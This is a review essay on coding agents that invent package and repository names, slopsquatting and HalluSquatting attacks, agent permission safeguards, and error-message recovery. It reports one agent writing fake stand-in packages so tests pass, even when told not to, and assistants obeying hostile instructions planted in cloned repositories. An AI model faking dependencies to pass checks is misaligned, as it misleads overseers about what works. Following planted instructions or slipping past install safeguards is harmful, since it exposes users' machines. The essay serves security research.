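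The plain models invented no packages on most tasks, but typically two to four on the worst ones. Agents roughly halved the rate. Cursor, which uses live lookups, had the lowest rate but still invented some packages. Park presents the counts as a colour chart and gives no exact percentages.

The lookups may not explain Cursor's better result, because Cursor also picked its own model for each task and Park reports no run with the lookups switched off. The choice of tasks also favours all three agents. Some of the ten tasks probably had high counts partly by chance, so even the plain models might have done better on a second attempt.

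The tasks supplied many of the missing names. The report reproduces five tasks and the 11 names that an agent got wrong in them. Eight were nonexistent libraries that the tasks asked for by name. Two were real npm packages in a list of Python packages. An agent invented the remaining name without such prompting.

The program that extracted names from the code also treated import names as package names. It counted `opentelemetry` in one GPT-4o answer as invented, although that is the import name of a real package, `opentelemetry-api`.

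Park's results therefore mostly show how agents respond when a user asks for a fictitious library, as in *Refusing the Impossible*. They also describe the packages in the agents' solutions, not those the agents installed while working.

### Dependencies in pull requests

Two studies have examined the dependencies that agents add in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Neither study reports how many of the packages or versions don't exist.

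Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and humans. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. A patched version was available for 87% of the vulnerable versions the agents chose. The agents and humans may have been doing different work, so the comparison is rough.

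Singla and colleagues looked for vulnerable versions by checking each package against a vulnerability database. A package that doesn't exist has no entry there, so this method would probably count it as safe.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a new dependency. Agents specified a version for 75% of the new dependencies, but Twist and Zhang didn't check whether those versions existed.

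The two studies give very different figures for how often agents add packages, though both used the same collection of pull requests. Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 new dependencies, while the percentages in Singla and colleagues' study imply about 24,000. Twist and Zhang covered fewer programming languages, which explains some of the gap. Their program may also have missed many additions, since it found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 pull requests for JavaScript and TypeScript, where developers add packages very often.

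Even a study that looked up every package would miss mistakes the agent fixed before opening the pull request. If an agent installed a wrong package and then replaced it, the pull request would look normal, although the wrong package's code might already have run.

### Agents that set up repositories

Some agents specialise in setting up machines to run other people's projects, so they may go through the cycle of failed imports and installs many times. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes one called Repo2Run. It saves the state of the system before each command that might change it and restores that state if the command fails. At the end, it turns the commands that worked into instructions for rebuilding the environment.

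In Repo2Run, a failed install leaves nothing behind, but installing the wrong package counts as a successful command, so the install command can end up in the recipe. The main check may not catch the error, because it only confirms that the project's tests load, not that they pass.

Matter built four small repositories, each of which needed a package that the agent could not obtain. In one, the package was supposedly on a private server that required a password. The agent SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5 Plus, wrote its own stand-in for the missing package in all 16 runs, and the tests then passed. Adding a rule against stand-ins to the prompt reduced this to 15 of 24 runs.

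Matter had more success with a simpler, purpose-built agent. In the 16 runs where the agent had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, neither of the two models tested wrote a stand-in.

A failed install doesn't always lead an agent to correct its code. If the agent writes a stand-in, the missing package seems to work and the tests pass, much as they would with a plain `Mock`. But Matter's repositories offered no honest way to pass the tests, whereas an agent that has invented a spreadsheet library can usually switch to a real one. SetupX did well when a solution existed, as when Matter removed a necessary component from each of three real projects and it recovered all three from public sources.

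**When the instructions contain a wrong name.** Bagmar and Saraf's study comes closest to measuring how often agents install the wrong package. They put wrong package names into the files of sample Python projects, then asked agents to set the projects up. They tested nine combinations of harness and model, with 40 wrong names and three runs per name.

The agents almost always caught obvious misspellings. They did worse with names that looked like another way of writing the real one, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, and with wrong names that came with a persuasive explanation. The table shows how many times out of 30 an agent ran the install command with the wrong name.

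| Harness and model | Plausible variant | Wrong name with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 28 | 17 |

Sonnet 4.6 appears twice, and its results differ between Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot, so the harness matters as well as the model.

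Across all nine combinations, agents ran the wrong install in 91 of 1,080 runs, or 8.4%. In 68 of those runs, the agent flagged the problem afterwards, which would have been too late if the package had been malicious. The wrong names came from the project's own files, which an agent has some reason to trust, so the 8.4% doesn't measure how often agents install wrong names they came up with themselves.

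In another of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the project's code contained an import error message that recommended a real package unrelated to the project. No agent followed the advice in any of the 90 runs. The agents were suspicious partly because neither the README nor the project's list of dependencies mentioned the package. An agent might be less suspicious of an import line it had written itself, but the test didn't cover that case.

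### Who approves the install

Whether an agent can install a guessed package without asking depends on its permission settings. The table shows what the documentation implies for `pip install` when the agent chose the package name.

| Agent | Default in an interactive session | Unattended or cloud run | Setting that removes the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A second model reviews the command | Refuses, unless the user has arranged approval in advance | `bypassPermissions` |
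| Cursor | Runs the command in a sandbox if possible, otherwise a second model reviews it | Cloud agents never ask | Run Everything |
| Codex | Asks the user, because the command needs the network | The cloud version is offline while the agent works | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` |

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews most commands. By default, the classifier lets the agent install dependencies declared in the project's files. The version of this rule that Willison quoted in March 2026 did not cover "agent-chosen package names" or dependency lists that the agent had changed during the session. Without the second exclusion, an agent could add a guessed package name to the list and then install everything on it.

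Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that the classifier is safer than asking users, who approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the classifier may catch fewer bad installs because a guessed package name looks much less suspicious than these commands.

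These checks don't apply in every session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with `bypassPermissions` on. Unattended runs start in a stricter mode, which denies any command that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance. But users often allow commands too broadly. For example, a rule that allows every Python command also allows `python -m pip install`.

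According to Cursor's *Terminal integration*, its agent installs dependencies automatically, depending on the user's settings. By default, the agent runs commands in a sandbox (a restricted environment) whenever it can, and only commands that can't use the sandbox go to a classifier. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists PyPI and npm among the sites that the sandbox can reach. An install into the project's own folder could therefore run without any review of the package's name. The sandbox limits what a hostile package can do but doesn't prevent it from running.

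**Codex** has the strictest default of the three. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access unless the user allows it. The cloud version installs the specified dependencies, then disconnects from the internet before the agent starts work, unless the user has changed this setting.

An agent working offline may also mistake a real package for an invented one if it reads only the last line of pip's output. When pip can't connect to PyPI, it prints connection warnings but usually ends with "No matching distribution found", as it does for a package that doesn't exist.

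An agent with permission to install packages can still get a package's name wrong. Bagmar and Saraf found that none of the four harnesses they tested automatically checked packages against PyPI before installing them.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents choose and install a package that exists but is the wrong one. Studies that count invented packages usually treat any name in the registry as valid, so their figures leave out these errors.

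Churilov's results allow a rough estimate of how often an agent would install a package that someone registered after a model invented its name. About 4% of package mentions were invented, and about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. If an agent installed every package it named, about 4 in 10,000 installs would fetch one of these new packages. The figure could be higher if attackers registered the names that models invent most often. The estimate also leaves out wrong names that were already taken, such as `tabula`, which may well be a more common problem.

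To measure this directly, researchers would give agents ordinary programming tasks on isolated machines with access to a real registry, and record every install command. They would then check whether each package came from the project whose functions the code was trying to use. The same records would show whether agents respond to a failed install by looking up the right package name, switching to another library or writing a stand-in.

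Researchers could run a quicker check on the existing pull requests. For each of the roughly 24,000 dependencies that agents added, they could look up whether the package and any specified version existed on the day the agent proposed it.

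## Attacks that register the names models invent

Attackers can register the package names that models invent and wait for agents or developers to install the packages. In harmless trials, such names attracted downloads, but confirmed attacks are rare. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names after about six months, and one was known to have been registered with malware.

*Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) gave an early description of the attack. The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. Andrew Nesbitt, a software developer, recalls discussing registry logs that month with Seth Larson, who works on Python's security. The logs record requests for packages that don't exist, which are the names an attacker would most like to own. Nesbitt said the attack needed a name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon.

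### Why the attack needs recurring names

The number of people an attacker can reach depends on how often the model repeats an invented name. Suppose developers ask a model the same question 5,000 times a month. A name that appears in 20% of the answers is shown to developers 1,000 times. If the model invents a different name each time, an attacker who registers one of them reaches almost nobody.

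Spracklen and colleagues found that many invented names return when the prompt is repeated. In 2024, Lanyado asked four models 20 questions that had each produced an invented package before, repeating each question 100 times. The figures for "repetitiveness" were lower, ranging from 13.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 24.2% for Cohere's model. Lanyado doesn't define the measure, but if it is the share of repeats that returned the same name, an attacker who registered one name would reach between about one in seven and one in four of the people who asked the question.

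A name that several models invent reaches more people. Lanyado found 215 names that all four models produced.

Outsiders can't register every invented name. The .NET registry reserves prefixes for companies such as Microsoft and Google. Go has no central registry, and many invented Go packages point to a web domain or GitHub account that someone already owns. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team an early list of shared names, the team replied that its rules left 41 of them, well under half, open to registration. The security company Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names to be open.

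### Two harmless trials

Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered a command-line tool with that name, but it came in a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the wrong name, and another under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. He reports more than 30,000 authentic downloads of the first package in three months. He also found the wrong install command in the instructions for an Alibaba research project, which a news report in the AI Incident Database identifies as GraphTranslator.

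The figure of 30,000 is uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024 and says nobody knows how many resulted from generated code.

The second doubt matters more, because anyone who used the `huggingface-cli` command could have guessed that the package had the same name, without help from a model. Downloads of the nonsense package help estimate scanner traffic, but not how many downloads came from these people or from Alibaba's readers. PyPI also counts downloads rather than users, and a company's automated build system can download the same package hundreds of times. A better control would have been an equally natural wrong name that models didn't suggest.

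The second trial began with instruction files for agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, says he found the name of a nonexistent npm package, `react-codeshift`, in 237 GitHub repositories. He traced it to a single update on 17 October 2025, which added 47 "skills", files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. A language model had written them, and at least two contained an `npx` command, which downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

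Nearly all the other repositories were copies of the first, including one in Japanese. A model therefore needed to invent the name only once, because copying kept it in circulation whether or not any model produced it again.

Eriksen registered the name with an empty package on 14 January 2026. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to mirrors and scanners, and 12 over the next five days. Because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero after the first day, he concludes that agents following the skills caused the later ones. That is plausible, but the counts don't show who ran the command, and a person reading the file could have done so. The later downloads also averaged fewer than three a day, compared with more than 300 a day for Lanyado's 30,000 over three months.

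### Was `unused-imports` a model's invention?

Nobody has published evidence that a model invented the name `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package often cited as a real slopsquatting attack. Koi Security reported it in October 2025 as one of 126 malicious packages in a campaign it called PhantomRaven, which together had more than 86,000 downloads. OSV (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists the package as malicious. The legitimate package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for the JavaScript code checker ESLint.

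Koi says that an AI assistant "might suggest" the shorter name, but doesn't describe a test in which one did. Koi also says that some victims installed the campaign's packages because an AI recommended them, but doesn't explain how it knows this.

The name may have a simpler source. ESLint lets users leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix when they list plugins in a configuration file, so many real projects contain the bare name `unused-imports`. A person or a model could copy it from there into an install command.

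Other packages in the campaign suggest an older attack called dependency confusion, in which someone publishes a public package with the same name as a company's private one and gives it a high version number, because some installers prefer the highest version. Many names on Koi's list look like those of private company packages. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* describes one package that reached version 99.0.0, and the OSV record for `unused-imports` lists version 9.9.0. A high version number would not help an attacker who relied only on invented names, since no other package would have the same name.

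The motive is disputed too. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, identified 88 more packages from the same campaign. The packages' author, reportedly a known security researcher, then told them there was no malicious intent. The author said the data were meant to show organisations that they were vulnerable and to support possible bug bounty reports, for which companies pay. One publishing account on Koi's list has "hackerone" in its name, and HackerOne is a bug bounty platform.

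Misal and Raj softened their language but still had reasons to classify the packages as malware. The packages collected far more data than a test needed, nothing in them mentioned research, and the author could change the code at any time without publishing a new version. However, Misal and Raj say no passwords or other secrets appear to have been taken, whereas Koi had described the theft of npm tokens and GitHub credentials.

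In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas calls the package "potentially" a deliberate example and concedes that Aikido, Eriksen's employer, can't prove what attackers intend with such names. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, but Durnas suggests that these could come from old documentation or other packages' dependency lists as easily as from AI recommendations.

Researchers could ask models from mid-2025 for an ESLint add-on that removes unused imports and see whether they give the short name. That would show whether those models could have led users to install the package, but not why its author chose the name.

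### Repositories with the wrong owner

Models also invent the addresses of code repositories. A GitHub address contains an owner's name and a repository's name, but users often remember only the second. If a user asks an agent to clone a repository (download a copy) and gives only its name, the model may have to supply the owner's.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call this attack "HalluSquatting". They asked six models for commands to clone ten popular repositories created in 2025 and five created between 2013 and 2018, repeating each request 100 times. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent repositories and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 27% of answers about the recent repositories, nobody had registered the owner's name on GitHub, so an attacker could have registered it. Many other answers named an existing but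 unrelated account.

A repository's owner is an arbitrary fact of the kind covered by Kalai and Vempala's theorem, and a model can't have learned the owner of a project that appeared after its training. The models got a recent repository right only if it predated their training cutoff. The 92.4% therefore comes largely from questions the models couldn't answer from memory, and it covers only ten repositories. The models usually guessed on such questions, which is more worrying than the figure itself.

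Agents that can search the web can look up a repository's owner instead of guessing. The table shows how often two command-line assistants named the wrong owner for the recent repositories, counting only runs that produced a usable address.

| Assistant and model | Runs with a web search | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 15% | 82% |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
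| Cursor CLI, two Gemini and two GPT models | 59–99% | 1.5–8% |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |

In a separate set of 1,381 Cursor CLI runs, the address was wrong 6.6% of the time when the agent searched first and 99.1% of the time when it didn't. The wording of the request affected whether the agent searched. For one repository, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to clone it, but searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command. Gemini 3 Flash did roughly the opposite.

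Spira and colleagues then tested the whole attack on one popular project. They registered the owner name that models most often invented and put a copy of the real project there. Six coding assistants fetched the copy in 7 to 20 of 20 runs, depending on the assistant and model. When the researchers added hostile instructions to the files, the assistants carried them out in 4 to 13 of 20 runs. According to the paper's ethics statement, the public copy was harmless and the researchers added the instructions only on their own test machine.

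The researchers found a similar weakness in personal assistants that install skills from ClawHub, an online marketplace. In 127 of 140 runs, the assistant requested a skill under a name that nobody had registered. But the researchers chose 14 skills whose names seemed likely to cause this error, so this is not the error rate for skills in general. In half of the cases, the title shown to users differed from the registered name, much as a Python library's import name can differ from its package name.

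Because the public copies were harmless, the study didn't test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught real malware. ClawHub replied that registering a name is not enough for an attack, since its automated reviews block malicious releases, but said it was considering reserving high-risk names. GitHub saw no security flaw in its service, because users are meant to be able to create repositories under available names. OpenAI and Anthropic said the reports were outside the scope of their bug bounty programmes. Google passed its report to a product team.

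### When the documentation is wrong

An agent can also request an unregistered package because it has correctly copied the name from a company's documentation. Many websites now publish files called `llms.txt` or `llms-full.txt` to help AI agents use their content. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 such files, of which 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain.

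The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each install, and these included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

Lanyado and Eriksen had only download counts, so these records are much better evidence that agents inside companies install unclaimed packages. They don't show how often models invent names, because the names came from the documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation with hallucinated content as possible causes. Models may therefore have invented some of the names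 first, as happened with `react-codeshift`, but nobody has published a breakdown by cause.

People put the names of nonexistent packages in documentation before agents read it. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, in July 2025 and getting an error because the package they named did not exist on npm. A model that never invented a name would still be exposed to this kind of attack if it followed such instructions.

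### What happened to 2,282 invented names

Five models invented 2,282 names in April 2026, and Churilov's registry records show that somebody had registered 25 of them (1.1%) by 7 November.

An accident also allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names attracts registrations. On 29 April, Churilov sent PyPI and Socket a confidential list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day, Churilov mistakenly uploaded the list to a public code repository and an open archive, where it stayed until November. The other invented names remained private.

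| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered |
|---|---|---|
| All names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |
| Main test, comparing similar names | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 |

The main test compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four models had invented, accounting for each name's length and how often it came up. It found no effect of publication, and its 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points.

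Churilov calculates that the study could reliably detect a rise in the registration rate from 1% only if it reached about 10.5%. Even if publication had raised the rate from 1% to 3%, the study would have had a 7% chance of finding no registrations among 87 names.

The list was also hard to find. People downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and one person copied the repository. Registry rules probably blocked many of the published names, which would have hidden any effect on the rest. Churilov's paper printed 13 of the names, which gave them more exposure, and the only published name that somebody registered was one of those 13. That could easily be chance, since a name picked at random from the 104 would be one of the 13 one time in eight.

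Of the 25 packages, one carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so the number of hostile packages could be anywhere from 1 to 23.

A registration alone doesn't prove bad intent. Researchers reserve names to protect people, as Eriksen did, and a developer might choose the same name for an honest project without knowing that models had invented it, because models tend to invent names that would suit a useful package. Churilov's study has no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model produced. If about 1% of those also acquired a package within six months, the study's result would not be evidence that invented names attract special attention.

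Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had replaced its 13 packages with placeholders. This doesn't show that the attackers got the names from models. The models may even have learned some of them from security reports about the malware. Churilov doesn't publish the names, so readers can't tell whether `unused-imports` is one of the 13 npm names.

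### How large is the threat?

Schneier expects attackers to exploit agents' trust in documentation and compares the danger to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached thousands of organisations through one company's software update. Spira and colleagues warn that attackers could use invented names to build botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Nesbitt suggests that models might reveal the names of companies' private packages and that attackers could then register those names publicly, but he says he knows of no case.

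The best-documented attack involves a web domain rather than a package. *Phantom Squatting*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that models repeatedly invent web domains for real brands and that criminals are registering them. Forkast reports that on 8 March 2026 a security system flagged one such domain, which appeared to belong to a national postal service's online marketplace. By 31 March, someone had registered it and set up a fake site to steal card details. The attacker used an AI coding assistant to build the site, but may have thought of the domain without one.

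A complete slopsquatting attack requires a model to invent a name, an attacker to register it, and a victim to install or visit it on a model's advice. None of the published cases clearly has all three.

| Case | Did a model invent the name? | Did an attacker register it? | Did a model lead people to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Yes | No, a researcher did | Probably some |
| `react-codeshift` | Almost certainly | No, a researcher did | Probably a few agents |
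| `unused-imports` | Not shown | Disputed | Not shown |
| Repository tested by Spira and colleagues | Yes | No, researchers did | Yes, in tests |
| Packages named in `llms.txt` files | Usually unknown | No, researchers did | Yes, agents following documentation |
| Churilov's npm package with malware | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Postal domain reported by Unit 42 | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

There have probably been more attacks than those confirmed. A victim who finds malware may have no record of where the package name came from, and registries often remove hostile packages before anyone studies them. However, many of the warnings come from companies that sell protection against such packages.

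Churilov's data put rough limits on the current risk. If all 22 uninspected packages were hostile, about 4 in 10,000 installs would fetch a hostile package, roughly the same as the earlier estimate for any newly registered package. If only the confirmed malware is hostile, the rate is about 2 in 100,000. Both figures assume that attackers don't target the names that models invent most often.

Slopsquatting is a workable attack, but few people seem to have used it so far. Wrong names in documentation seem to be the more immediate danger to companies that use agents, since a handful of those names led to dozens of real installs.

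## What real error messages change, during a task and in training

A clear error message can help an agent fix the call it just made, but it doesn't change the model. Unless the model is trained on such errors, it can invent the same name in its next session.

Recent models are good at repairing faulty calls. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave five OpenAI models faulty calls to recover from. The models recovered in 80–98% of cases, depending on the fault, even when the error message was only "Operation failed." There is less evidence about training. The clearest reduction in invented names came from checking every package a model named against PyPI's list, which cut one model's rate from 21% to under 3%.

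### One rejected filter

Suppose the agent in the late-orders example sends this request to a strict service:

`GET https://example.com/orders?limit=100&placeholder_late_only=true`

If the service replies only "400 Bad Request", the error doesn't show which part of the request is wrong. The agent may lower the limit or try another invented filter. If it drops the filter, the request succeeds but returns all the orders, so the result will be wrong unless the agent then picks out the late ones.

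A more helpful reply would be "Unknown parameter `placeholder_late_only`. Valid parameters: `limit`, `page`." This shows the agent that the service has no filter for late orders, so it fetches all the orders and compares the dates in code.

In training, the detailed message can have a drawback. Suppose that four of eight attempts use the invented filter, and the other four use the documented route and succeed. Of the four that used the filter, only one recovers with the bare code, while all four recover with the detailed message. The table shows the advantages under GRPO when the score depends only on the finished spreadsheet.

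| Reply to the invented filter | Scores with the filter | Scores with the documented route | Average advantage, filter | Average advantage, documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "400 Bad Request" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Unknown parameter and valid ones named | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the error is only a bare code, inventing a filter lowers the agent's reward, so training discourages it. A detailed message removes that penalty, but developers can still use one if they also score or correct the call itself.

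### How well agents repair a rejected call

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on sessions that stopped just after a tool call. Some of these calls were wrong. Given the tool's reply, the model had to notice any error and write the correct next call. GPT-4o had the best overall score, and the table shows its results by type of error.

| Error in the previous call | Noticed | Corrected |
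|---|---|---|
| The tool does not exist | 97.7% | 70.4% |
| A parameter name is missing or does not belong | 79.7% | 92.8% |
| A parameter has the wrong value | 86.2% | 90.2% |
| The tool exists but does not suit the task | 23.4% | 59.2% |

GPT-4o nearly always noticed when a tool didn't exist, but it then had to find the right one and fill in its arguments. It did better with wrong parameter names, where it already had the right tool. It failed to notice most unsuitable tools because they often accept the call and return a normal reply.

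These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test is partly artificial because GPT-4o invented many of the errors and some of the tools' replies. In ordinary benchmark runs, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o recovered from only 17–54% of its own errors, depending on the benchmark. In 70 of the 76 errors they classified on BFCL, GPT-4o chose an unsuitable tool, so there was often no error message to help it.

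Xu and Wu tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They replayed BFCL tasks up to a certain call, made that call fail, and returned one of several error texts. Each agent then continued from the same point, using only the tools in the task. The table shows how often the agents recovered, averaged over the five models.

| Why the call failed | "Operation failed." | Cause stated | Cause and a usable next step |
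|---|---|---|---|
| Required field missing | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong tool called | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Login expired | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Permission missing | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% |

The error message's wording hardly mattered when the call itself was wrong, because the agent could work out the mistake from its call and the list of tools. The wording mattered much more when the cause was outside the call. Agents told only about a rate limit usually stopped, while agents told to wait a few seconds and repeat a named call usually did so.

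Xu and Wu didn't test invented parameters. An agent that can see the schema should be able to find that mistake too, even from a bare failure code, but an agent calling a web service from memory has no schema to check.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested agents in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games in which only certain commands work at any moment. The agents repaired their commands much more often when the error message listed the commands that would work. Pointing to the faulty command without listing alternatives was not enough. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that, for one model, the list raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50.

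A detailed message can also mislead. In Xu and Wu's expired-login tests, agents had a login tool but no terminal. When the error message included an instruction to run a terminal command, recovery fell from 82% to 45% on average, and from 75% to 6% for GPT-6 Astra. An instruction to install a missing package could similarly distract an agent from checking the name. Bagmar and Saraf's agents resisted such advice, but the recommended package was unrelated to the project.

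Where the error message appears also affects recovery. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with software that restates a failed call in a new user message and adds a sentence on what to do next. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. Because of the added sentence, the test partly measures how well models follow instructions. On 24 other tasks, which mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data, the software did not measurably improve success.

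A model can also copy a failed call left in the conversation. Woo and colleagues cite a study of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, in which a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. A description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of this effect. Larger models may behave differently.

### Rehearsing the task first

An agent can also make its mistakes in a simulator before it calls the real tools. Zhang and colleagues let models rehearse BFCLv3 tasks in Gecko, which rejects calls that don't match a tool's schema. After each attempt, a language model judges whether the task is complete and lists what is missing. The agent can retry up to three times. If the judge approves an attempt, the plan from that attempt goes into the prompt for the real run.

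Rehearsal raised GPT-4o's score from 76.93% to 84.62% and GPT-5.5's from 75.63% to 81.11%. Most of the improvement did not come from correcting single calls. The overall score is an average over groups of tasks, so the published category scores show where GPT-4o's gain of 7.7 points came from:

| Type of task | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|
| Tasks with several turns | 3.7 points |
| Requests that no available tool can handle | 2.6 points |
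| Single-turn tasks that need a tool | 1.4 points |

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of Gecko and repeated the multi-turn tasks. Rehearsal with all parts in place raised GPT-4o's score on these tasks from 61.0% to 72.0%. Without the argument checks, the model scored 70.5%, a loss of 1.5 points, or about three tasks in 200. Without the judge's feedback, it scored 61.5%, so almost the whole gain disappeared.

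Error messages may still be useful despite this result, because GPT-4o had the schemas in view and so probably made few calls that the argument checks could catch. An agent working with undocumented tools might gain more from the checks, but Gecko can't check calls to a tool without a description of it.

Some of the gain may come simply from extra computation. Running GPT-4o five times on the multi-turn tasks and taking a majority vote raised its score to 66.0%. Voting used somewhat more text than rehearsal, and both used more than three times as much as a single run.

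### AgentRobustBench

Training that includes no errors can make a model worse at handling them. The clearest evidence comes from Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *AgentRobustBench* was first presented as *When Simulation Lies*. They took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, which produced 3,522 further test items.

| What they altered | Number of ways | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
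|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or the tool descriptions | 4 | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points |
| List of available tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name and wrong parameters | 10–20 points |
| Information for choosing between tools | 6 | A costly tool whose name suggests that it is cheap | About 40 points |
| Tool's reply | 6 | A timeout | About 30 points |

The typing errors are directly relevant to invented names because they are modelled on a reported failure in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents. In that case, a model copied a user's misspelling into a tool name and the program crashed. Such errors did little harm in the benchmark.

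To simulate the runtime errors in the last row, the harness intercepts the model's first tool call and returns an error instead of a result. The model gets a second turn and earns full credit if it then makes the correct call. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that larger models did not consistently handle these errors better.

They then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model, with *ToolRL*'s reward for correct tool names and parameters. They replaced *ToolRL*'s 4,000 ordinary examples with 3,984 altered ones. The alterations covered the first three rows of the table but no runtime errors.

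The table compares this model with others that also started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Accuracy after an error equals the published accuracy without an error minus the published loss.

| Training | Accuracy with no error | Accuracy after a runtime error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Imitating ordinary examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 points |
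| Reinforcement learning on ordinary examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

Training on altered examples reduced the loss by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points. But the released model's loss was 23.7 points before any of this training, so much of the improvement came from avoiding damage caused by training on ordinary examples. Two other small models also got worse after reinforcement learning on ordinary examples, with losses growing from 20.5 to 37.9 points and from 17.4 to 29.6 points.

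Training by imitation did far more harm. The model that learned by copying ordinary examples almost never made the right call after an error. It may have learned that a session ends after one tool call, whatever the tool returns. This is consistent with the idea that agents stop recovering from errors when the tools they train with never fail, but the experiment did not vary how strict the tools were.

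The altered examples made the model more persistent but no more accurate. Across the six kinds of runtime error, it gave up without making a call about 240 times, compared with 380 for the model trained on ordinary examples, but it made about 462 wrong calls, compared with 428. The model trained on ordinary examples made wrong calls about as often after an error as without one (36% of tasks), so giving up accounts for practically all of its loss in performance after errors.

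Persistence may not help with invented names. The benchmark's errors are meant to be temporary, so the agent has to make the same correct call again. A call with an invented parameter will fail every time until the agent changes it. One of the six errors Zhou and colleagues list is about a parameter that is "no longer valid", but the text they returned for it is about the format of the tool's output. No agent in the study had to respond to an error that named an unknown parameter.

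The scoring also rewards persistence where it may be unwise. One of the errors means that the agent's credentials are invalid or expired. An agent that stopped and told the user would score zero, although that might be right in a real application.

### Hints where the wrong call occurred

Reinforcement learning on real tools exposes a model to errors, but the final score may barely reflect them, as rStar2-Agent reports. Training models to diagnose failed calls improved recovery in a 2026 study that Xu and Wu cite, though diagnosis happens only after the first mistake.

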